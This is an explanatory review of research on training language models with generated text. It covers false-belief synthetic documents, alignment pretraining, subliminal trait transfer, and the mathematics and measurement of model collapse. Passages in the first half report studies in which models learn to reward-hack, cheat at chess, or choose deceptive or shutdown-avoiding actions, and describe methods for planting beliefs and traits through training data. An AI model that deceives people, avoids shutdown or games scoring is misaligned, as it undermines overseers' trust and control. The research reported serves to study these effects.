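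The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the most blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on plausible ones. The models could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but they still learned the contents.

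One kind of label that worked was an instruction, at the start of each training conversation, to pretend that certain false facts were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the models did not believe the facts. The researchers think the training probably changed how the models played a role, but not their ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document instead of a conversation only partly prevented the models from believing the facts.

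gabeorosan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reports small experiments that point the same way. Models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false, but believed it less if the label attributed it to a known fiction author or quoted an expert's rebuttal. Fiction and rebuttals are common in ordinary training text, so models may have learned how to treat them. That is only a guess, and the experiments are one person's early work.

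Models also have trouble discounting unreliable sources in their prompts, where they can see both the label and the claim. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two sources to summarise and told them to ignore the unreliable one. In one comparison, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compares models with the Bayesian ideal. A prompt contains a question with four options and says that a predictor has chosen D. It also says that the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The likelihood ratio for D is therefore

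r / ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r)

If r is 25%, the ratio is 1, so the prediction should make no difference. If r is 0%, the prediction rules out D. Yet both models in the experiment moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases.

Training can also remove a model's habit of saying where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in a special tag in the prompt. The original model often used these facts in its answers, but almost always mentioned their source. They then finetuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and tested it on new false facts. The model learned to present the tagged facts as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% to 86%. The resulting beliefs were less robust than those from ordinary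 synthetic document finetuning.

### Descriptions that training makes true

A document about how AI systems behave can be false when someone writes it and become true of the model trained on it. Training text can't change facts outside the model, such as the temperature at which cakes bake best.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the data was generated documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. In one model's documents the AI systems acted badly, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and in the other's they acted well.

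The researchers then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action. They had used some of these questions to generate the documents, and the others were new. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training data | Questions used for the documents | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
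| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because they made no difference on the new questions. But removing discussion of AI reduced bad choices, which suggests that such discussion in ordinary web text has some harmful influence.

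All four models then received the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

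The models were small, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition. The same AI model wrote all the questions, so similarities of style may have helped the effect carry over. Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

Other work suggests that descriptions can affect what models do as well as what they say they would choose. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in scoring but contained no examples of it. The models exploited such flaws more or less often depending on what the documents claimed. The researchers describe this work as preliminary. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on generated discussions of the document that sets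 out how they should behave. Two models later given identical training in good behaviour could still adopt different values, depending on which version of that document the discussions described.

A description can also change how a model generalises from its own misbehaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to exploit scoring flaws began to misbehave in other ways. Training on documents that broke the association between such exploits and bad character prevented this wider misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues failed to prevent a similar spread with their good examples, so the content of the documents may matter a great deal.

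Training on generated text makes a model's account of itself harder to use as evidence. Suppose developers train a model on documents that describe it as honest, then ask it whether it is honest. It would probably say yes even if the documents had changed only its answers to such questions. To find out whether the training had made it honest, the developers would have to give it chances to deceive someone and see what it did.

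### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In all these experiments, someone reading the training text could have seen what a model might learn from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and finetune a "student" on the rest. In some cases, the student then says "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

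The numbers contain no claim about cats for the student to believe. But the teacher's instructions slightly change which digits it picks, and excluding the places where the teacher's and student's choices differ removes the effect. One explanation is that the two models start with the same parameters, so adjustments that help the student match the unusual digits also make it more like the teacher in other ways. This would fit the finding that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has different parameters.

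Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It depended on LoRA, a form of finetuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model's parameters and leaving the originals unchanged. The effect was weak if this addition was too small or too large, and vanished when they adjusted all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before finetuning. Afterwards, it mentioned them in 50% when the test used the same standing instructions as its finetuning, but in only 13% without them.

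More complicated traits can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student finetuned on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess, and students finetuned on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

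These students were also trained with LoRA, so the results don't resolve the doubts about full finetuning. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each point, which contain more information than the numbers alone. Text on the web doesn't come with these probabilities.

In another experiment, a model picked up a skill from ordinary text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests, and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student model finetuned on the answers improved at letter counting from 27% to 44%. Another student, finetuned on answers to the same requests from a model without the letter-counting training, scored 27%. Even a careful reader of the teacher's answers would have had no reason to expect the improvement, so developers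 who generate training data with a model closely related to the one they are training could run the same comparison.

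## Why do models degrade when trained on the output of earlier models?

The experiments in the last section mostly involved a single round of training on generated text. On the web, the process can repeat with every new model. The data processing inequality implies that such a loop can't gain information about the world if nothing else enters it. But it doesn't explain why models get worse, or how fast. Very simple models help because we can calculate what happens in each round.

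### How a rare word disappears

Suppose a text has M words, and one particular word occurs in it only once. The simplest language model counts how often each word occurs, then writes a new text of M words by drawing them at random with the same frequencies. Each draw misses the rare word with probability 1 − 1/M, so the chance that the new text doesn't contain it at all is

(1 − 1/M)^M ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

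for any large M. A second model trained only on the new text gives the missing word a probability of zero. It will never write the word, and neither will any later model.

Words that survive become more frequent on average, so a rare word can become common by luck. But any word can vanish in any round, and none can come back. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show that the process must end in a single outcome, here one word repeated M times. A word that made up 5% of the original text has a 5% chance of being the last one left. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare items "early model collapse". In "late model collapse", the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Other researchers define collapse differently, which matters for judging how dangerous it is.

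The time a word lasts depends mainly on how often it occurred at the start. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that a word with c occurrences in the original text is still present after k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−c/k). For rare words, their analysis also gives a nearly exact value:

| Occurrences in the original text | Still present after 10 rounds | Still present after 100 rounds |
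|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues also tested models that predict each word from the few words before it, using Wikipedia text and a million generated tokens per round. The share of the vocabulary that survived stayed close to what their theory predicted, although the theory covers only models that ignore context.

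They conclude that relatively frequent words and phrases could survive very many rounds. This is less reassuring for facts that only a few pages mention, such as the name of a village's first doctor, because those facts start near the top of the table.

### Why a bell curve shrinks

Collapse also happens with measurements. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Someone measures 100 people, calculates the mean and variance, and draws 100 artificial heights from the bell curve with those values. The next model fits a new curve to the artificial heights, and so on. If m is the mean, v the variance and n the number of heights per round, then

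m_{k+1} = m_k + a random step with variance v_k / n

v_{k+1} = v_k × a random factor that averages 1

The variance shrinks even though the factor averages 1, because the factors multiply. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original value. With 100 heights per round, the variance typically falls by about 1% each time, so the standard deviation is around 6 cm after 100 rounds and less than a millimetre after 1,000. The average variance over many runs stays the same, but only because a few runs end up with an enormous spread. Suresh and colleagues prove that the spread goes to zero in a time roughly proportional to n.

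Meanwhile, the mean drifts, typically by about 1 cm in the first step. Nothing pulls it back towards 170 cm, because no later model has any data from real people. The steps shrink as the spread does, and the mean settles at a random value, typically about 8 cm from the true one. The final model might therefore describe a population in which everyone is 178 cm tall.

The only source of error in these examples is that the samples are finite. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and consider it the main cause of collapse. They also identify functional expressivity error, which arises when a model can't represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of adults and toddlers together wrongly predicts many people about 120 cm tall. The third type, functional approximation error, comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best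 parameters even with unlimited data.

Larger samples correct only sampling errors. These errors also differ from round to round, so they partly cancel out, whereas a flaw in the training procedure may bias every model in the same direction.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125M. They finetuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, the model wrote the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, had it write another, and so on. They ran the experiment five times.

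When training used none of the original data, perplexity on the real articles rose from 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When every round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. That version also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

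Later models generated more passages to which the original model assigned a very high probability, but also more that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model trained on generated text mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation, the text was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

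### How much of the damage came from beam search?

The models in this experiment generated text using beam search rather than picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step, here five, and outputs the most probable one it has found. If a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, random sampling produces the second word about once in ten times, but beam search may never produce it. The loss then comes from the search method rather than chance, so a larger sample wouldn't prevent it.

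A low temperature has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose writers use one word 60% of the time and a synonym 40%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. Even if each model learns its training data perfectly from an unlimited sample, the first word's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared ways of generating text over nine generations of GPT-2, released in 2019, and the more recent SmolLM2. They used the same Wikipedia dataset for both models and trained each generation only on continuations written by the previous one. The table shows perplexity on real articles.

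| | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on generated text | 29 | 13 |
| After nine generations with beam search | 78 | 89 |
| After nine generations with random sampling | 59 | 15 |
| After nine generations at a temperature of 0.9 | 45 | 24 |
| After nine generations using only the 50 likeliest tokens | 48 | 19 |

With SmolLM2, random sampling avoided nearly all the damage that beam search caused. With GPT-2, random sampling did worse than the methods that avoid unlikely tokens. GPT-2's text became more varied than human text but no longer resembled human writing, possibly because GPT-2 gives too much probability to tokens that make no sense in context, and the next model learns them as normal. Excluding unlikely tokens removes many of these errors, but it also removes correct but rare words.

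Drayson and colleagues call the collapse under beam search unrealistic and leave beam search out of their later experiments. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers have largely stopped using it for conversation and creative writing. The OPT-125M result is therefore good evidence that repeatedly training on a model's most likely output does harm, but weaker evidence about text that models write today. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish how many of the eight points of perplexity came from beam search.

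### Replacing old data or adding to them

In the examples so far, each model's training data replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic, because old web pages don't disappear when models write new ones. They compared this setup with one in which data accumulate, so that each model trains on the original data and everything generated since.

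They worked out the difference for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y from several features x by giving each feature a weight. The first model estimates the weights from real examples, and its estimate is off by some error e₁. It then generates new values of y for the same x, with fresh random noise. A model trained only on these values inherits e₁ and adds an error e₂ of its own. If the data are replaced every time, the total error after n generations is

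e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … + e_n

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so the expected squared error is n times that of the first model.

If the data accumulate, the second model learns from two equally large batches. The real batch is off by e₁ and the generated one by e₁ + e₂, so the average is off by e₁ + e₂/2. The third model averages over three batches, with errors of e₁, e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃, which gives e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. After n generations, the total is

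e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + e_n/n

and the expected squared error, as a multiple of the first model's, is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.645

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case in which each dataset is as large as it would be with accumulation, but the latest model generates all of it. The squared error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, slowly but without limit.

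| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger datasets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

So accumulation works only partly because it provides more data. Keeping the old data, including the real examples, stops the error from growing without limit. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other statistical models.

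Accumulating data limits the error but does not reduce it. The first model's error e₁ remains in full however much data the later models generate. With one real batch and nine generated ones, the squared error rises by 55%, whereas ten real batches would have reduced it to about a tenth of its original value.

The same paper reports tests with small language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The smallest model, with 9 million parameters, started with a perplexity of 6.2 (perplexities here are converted from the paper's losses). With replacement, its perplexity reached 10.9 in the fourth generation and 18.4 in the tenth. With accumulation, it was 5.7 in the fourth generation. Larger models, with up to 126 million parameters, followed the same pattern. The slight improvement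 with accumulation may simply reflect longer training, because the models took more steps as the dataset grew.

These tests also support the suspicion about likely text. When the models wrote the stories at a temperature of 0.3 and each generation's stories replaced the earlier data, perplexity rose to about 19,000 by the tenth generation, a level at which a model is practically useless. Adding the new stories to the earlier data prevented this too.

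### What an average can hide

Perplexity averages over a whole text, so it may hardly change when a model loses something rare. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found signs of such a loss in a generator of celebrity faces. Accumulating data greatly slowed the generator's decline, and the faces still varied in major ways, such as by gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

Counting the rare items may not reveal the problem either. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on a mixture of fresh and generated pictures of clothing and accessories, with some of the generated ones deliberately distorted. At the end, an automatic classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original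 share. The distortion had altered images of other items just enough for the classifier to label them as bags, and it had made real bags less typical.

Running six generations for every possible mixture would take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues developed a way to predict the risk of losing most of the rare items. They train many models for one generation each, measure how the output depends on the number of rare items in the training data, and calculate what would happen over six generations. For nine of ten simple generators, the predicted risk was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed from generation to generation, it was off by 16.

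### Can 1% of synthetic data stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) find in *Strong Model Collapse* that a fixed share of synthetic data, even 1%, can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This seems to contradict the conclusion of Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

They also analyse linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. The synthetic examples follow slightly wrong weights. Let c² be the average squared error of predictions made with those weights, and p the synthetic share of the data. With a lot of data, the fitted weights are close to a weighted average of the right and wrong ones, so they are off by a fraction p of the difference, and the squared error is p²c². In the simplest case, the total error is approximately

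σ²d / n + p²c²

where n is the number of examples, d the number of features and σ² the variance of the noise. More data shrink the first term but not the second.

The size of the second term determines how far more data can reduce the error. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 features. If 10% of the data are synthetic, the error can't fall below about 0.01, and the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples. If 1% are synthetic, the limit is 0.0001, and the terms are equal at a million examples. So 1% synthetic data eventually stops progress, but only after the error has become very small. Developers can lower the limit by giving the synthetic data less weight, but they can remove it only by reducing that weight to zero.

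The two papers' findings are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues find that error doesn't keep growing over many generations if the data accumulate, while Dohmatob and colleagues find that more data don't keep reducing error if some of the data are consistently wrong. These findings can both be true of the same model if its error stays at a fixed level. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, synthetic data are harmless when c² is zero, as it would be for generated answers that are right on average, because the second term vanishes.

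Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on a dataset of children's stories, then mixed stories written by the model into that dataset. Even moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but their experiment does not show this. They also trained models of different sizes on generated stories alone. The larger models did better with less than about 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion, so using a larger model does not reliably prevent the harm.

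### How much fresh data is enough?

New human writing also keeps appearing on the web, mixed with unlabelled generated text. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this situation for bell curves like the one for heights. In each round, a new batch combines fresh real data with output from the latest model. The next model is trained on all the data collected so far, without distinguishing real from generated.

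They prove exactly when the model converges to the truth. For each round, take the fresh real data that arrive and divide them by all the data collected so far. The model converges if the sum of these fractions grows without limit, and otherwise its error never reaches zero. If all batches are equally large and r_t is the real share of batch t, the sum behaves like

r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/3 + r₄/4 + …

If 1% of every batch is real data, the sum grows without limit, so the model converges. It still converges if the real share falls towards zero slowly, as 1/log t. But if the share falls faster, as 1/√t, the sum stays finite and some error always remains.

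Convergence can be far too slow to be useful, however. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to the amount of data, as it would with real data alone. Above one half, progress slows sharply:

| Synthetic share of each batch | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times as much |
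| 90% | 32 times as much |
| 99% | 10¹⁵ times as much |

In one set of calculations, a million data points, 90% of them synthetic, gave an estimate about as accurate as 100 real points would. Someone who could identify the 100,000 real points and discard the rest would get the accuracy of all 100,000, about a thousand times as many.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on small photographs. As long as some of the new images were real, every later generation was better than the first. The improvement slowed as the synthetic share rose, and at a high share it eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that a better training method or a larger model might help.

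A model can survive 99% synthetic data in the bell-curve analysis, while 1% stops progress in the analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues, because their source of synthetic data is always equally wrong. In the bell-curve analysis, each new model generates the next batch, so the synthetic data get better as the models do. The bell curve is also exactly the right shape for the real data, so the only errors are random ones from sampling.

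*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) accounts for errors from imperfect training in diffusion models, the type behind many image and video generators. Each model trains only on a mixture of fresh real data and the latest model's output. If f is the share of fresh data, an error made m rounds ago shrinks to about (1 − f)^(2m) of its original size. After ten rounds, about 12% of an error remains with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth with 50%. But each round also adds a new error. Unless these new errors become smaller over time, the model's output never fully matches the real data, however quickly the old errors fade. The results apply when nearly all of the new errors are small.

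*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models need more human data than earlier work implied. It considers a model that chooses among n possible outcomes, such as words, and argues that the earlier work measured the model's error badly by using Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between probabilities). If two writers each use half of the n words equally often and have no words in common, the distance between them is 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 words but only 0.002 for a million. With a large vocabulary, this measure makes almost any two distributions look nearly identical.

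They use the Fisher–Rao distance instead, which for distributions p and q is

arccos(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + … + √(p_n q_n))

For the two writers, every product is zero, so the distance is π/2, the largest possible value, for any vocabulary size. If the ratio of human to synthetic data grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, n, the Euclidean error falls in proportion to 1/n. To guarantee that the Fisher–Rao error falls at the same rate, the ratio has to grow faster than n^(5/2). Doubling the number of outcomes then multiplies the required ratio by more than 5.6, compared with 2 for the Euclidean measure.

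This is a guarantee for the worst case, and Marchi and colleagues don't prove that a lower ratio would cause collapse. Their calculation also assumes that the training error for each outcome can stay equally large as n grows, even though the average probability of an outcome shrinks. Real models may therefore need much less human data than the formula suggests. But the choice of distance matters, because a developer who used Euclidean distance could overlook the loss of a large part of the vocabulary.

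Their equations also show that human data can limit a distortion that recurs in every round. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 raised a word's share from 60% to 96% in three rounds. If human writers and the model each supply half of the new data, and training is otherwise perfect, the share settles at 75%. If human writers supply nine tenths, it settles at about 61%.

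## Is model collapse a danger for models trained on today's web?

The answer depends partly on what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, sometimes several in the same paper. They fall into three families:

- The model gets worse at predicting real data. Some papers require a catastrophic rise in average error, some count any rise compared with training on real data alone, and some require the error to keep growing without limit.
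- The output loses the shape of the real data. It may lose nearly all its variety, lose its rare cases, drop or blur together whole kinds of item, or include things that never occur in the real data.
- Additional data help less than they would if all the data were real.

Two teams can therefore look at the same graph and disagree about whether it shows collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained a face generator on data that included its own output. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

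The well-known experiment with OPT-125M is just as ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that perplexity rose, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They count this as collapse only in the sense that later models wrote things the original model would never have produced.

### How long would total collapse take?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a realistic study should match how leading developers train models. Developers use more computing power, more data and better filtering with each generation. Generated text accumulates alongside human text, and the human share falls. In many of the most alarming experiments, researchers instead deleted all the earlier data after each round.

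Even with deletion, total collapse could be extremely slow. In the word-counting model, where the process ends with one word repeated forever, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the size of the text times the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text available, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. Ignoring the entropy would give a more cautious estimate, but still far more rounds than anyone will ever run.

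This is a good reason not to worry about total collapse, but rare items are still at risk, because a word that occurs only once can disappear in the first round no matter how long the text is.

Their forecast reflects this difference. They expect models to lose some rare cases and some kinds of item, but they don't expect a catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They can't say how many will be lost or how quickly, but they warn that minorities may bear much of the loss. They also think additional data may become less useful.

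### How much of the web do models write?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. It estimates that, excluding pages with very little text, about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

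AI detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the researchers corrected for them. They measured false alarms on pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, and missed cases on texts of known origin. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (r − f) / (s − f)

where r is the share of all pages that the detector flags, f the share of human pages it flags and s the share of AI pages it flags. For English pages, their main detector had an f of 4.5% and an s of about 72%, so a raw figure of 20% would become 23%.

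The correction is much less reliable for languages other than English. The detector caught only 36% of AI text in the non-English tests, and it wrongly flagged 28.5% of the human-written pages that combined English with another language as AI-generated. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages the researchers had no test texts for.

Other researchers have studied different parts of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, applies the same detector to English-language pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the Internet Archive to examine newly published websites. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only articles and averages the results of three detectors.

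| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% | Poor detection outside English |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% | Depends on the estimated rate of missed AI text |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% | No correction for detector errors |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | Only 10 to 15% of pages give a date |
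| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% | Judges each page by one paragraph |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | Tested for misses only on unedited AI articles |

Some of these figures differ because new pages contain more AI text than old ones. But that can't explain why two teams using the same archive and detector got 33% and 10% for English pages of all ages. If the detector catches 72% of AI text, correcting for what it misses raises Pew's 10% to 14% at most, which closes only a little of the gap. The rest may come from the detector's settings, or from Visokay and colleagues leaving out pages with under 500 characters of text. Their 95% interval for all languages, 22.9 to 24.4%, doesn't reflect this kind of disagreement, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

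Pew Research Center also compared the detector with a commercial one and found that they agreed on 96% of pages. The same company makes both, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems. Visokay and colleagues found that a later commercial version tended to miss the same texts as the open one, and left the commercial version out of their estimate to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

In the bell-curve analysis by Turgeman and Tirer, progress slows sharply once more than half of each new batch of data is synthetic. New English articles are already close to that level, although Graphite finds that their AI share has barely changed since early 2025. But the comparison probably makes the web look worse than it is, because detectors measure who chose the words, and what a model learns about the world depends on where the claims came from. If the owner of a dog-walking service asks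 a chatbot to rewrite a list of prices, the page counts as AI text even though it contains information that no model had.

AI text is also spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites and 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. On American government and university domains, the share was about 6%. So developers who favour established sources will collect less AI text.

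### Does it reach the training data?

Outsiders can't check this for most leading models. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) report that technical papers on the models they examined stopped giving specific information about training data after 2023.

Public datasets provide some evidence. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of FineWeb, a training set built from Common Crawl, for pages made by Nepenthes. This tool traps web crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. The search covered more than 443 million documents and found one such page, which included a sentence about the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch". FineWeb's language filter had classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. About 3% of archived maze pages passed a reconstruction of the full filtering process.

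Nepenthes builds its sentences from simple word statistics, so this search does not directly measure how much text from language models is in FineWeb. But if the filters let some obvious nonsense through, they are unlikely to stop a fluent article that gives the wrong date for a battle.

### Text that developers generate on purpose

Developers also add generated text deliberately, and the results depend on the kind of text. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third restated web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on restated text was no faster than training on ordinary text. Training only on textbook-style material that a model had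 made up led to clearly higher losses on many kinds of text.

In the experiments, the best share of restated text was around 30%. Restated text caused no degradation at the scales tested, but mixtures with textbook-style material showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. This makes sense because only the restatements draw on human documents. The experiments covered a single round of training on synthetic data, so they don't show what would happen if each new model restated the previous one's restatements.

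Developers have used large proportions of synthetic text. The text generated for Arcee's Trinity Large, for example, would make up about 40% of its training mix.

Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain a large gain from training on restated text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports a check that flagged any generated document sharing ten consecutive words or word fragments with a test question. In the worst case, it flagged 0.057% of documents, though it would miss a thoroughly reworded question.

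A small amount of human data can also make a big difference. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) finetuned models to verify claims and answer questions about a text, gradually replacing the human-written training examples with ones written by GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did a lot of harm. Including 125 human examples among 5,000 reliably helped. On one dataset, 200 extra human examples helped as much as about 17,000 extra synthetic ones. The tasks were narrow and the generator was old, so the proportions may not apply to pretraining.

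### Does continued progress rule out collapse?

Models have kept improving while AI text has spread, as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the recent forecasting results show. This is strong evidence against some early warnings, which suggested that web text would make leading models useless.

It is much weaker evidence about the milder definitions of collapse. If better training methods alone would have cut a model's error by 50%, but generated web text raised the remaining error by 10%, the error would still fall by 45%, and the loss would be easy to miss. Much recent progress may also come from later stages of training. Dolezal and colleagues expect collapse to affect these stages less because they mostly use newly generated data or data from interactive environments.

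Success at proofs and forecasts would not show whether a model had forgotten rare facts, such as who a village's first doctor was. To find out, developers could train two models with the same computing power and the same amount of text, one with AI text from recent crawls and one with human text in its place, then test both on rare facts. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) ran a finetuning check and found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text, but their experiment was too small to settle the question for large models.

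### Is the web becoming more uniform?

Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar websites were in meaning by converting their text to lists of numbers and comparing the lists. AI websites were 33% more similar to one another than human ones. They were also about twice as positive in tone. In months with more AI text, the sampled websites were more alike overall (correlation 0.47).

That correlation doesn't prove AI text caused the change, since anything else that grew steadily over those three years would also correlate with it. The direct comparison between AI and human websites is more convincing, although the two groups may have covered different topics.

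Dolezal and colleagues found no significant decline in variety of style, but they had only 33 months of data, which can't rule out a fairly strong decline. Bestvater and colleagues found that among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes have become about twice as common as they were in early 2023. Models trained on these pages will probably reproduce such habits, but that matters less than losing a fact or a point of view.

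### What happens when models train on each other?

Most collapse experiments train a model on its own output, but the web contains text from many models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, examine whether having many models helps prevent "knowledge collapse", a decline towards a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. They divided a set of Wikipedia articles among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each round, every copy trained on its share and wrote new text. The researchers then mixed all the new text and divided it again.

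A single model did best at first because it had the most data. But over ten rounds, a group of four had the lowest average perplexity, and the group of 16 started badly but improved. The advantage of having several models grew when the researchers used larger models, and it remained when they added 10% real data in each round or sampled tokens at random.

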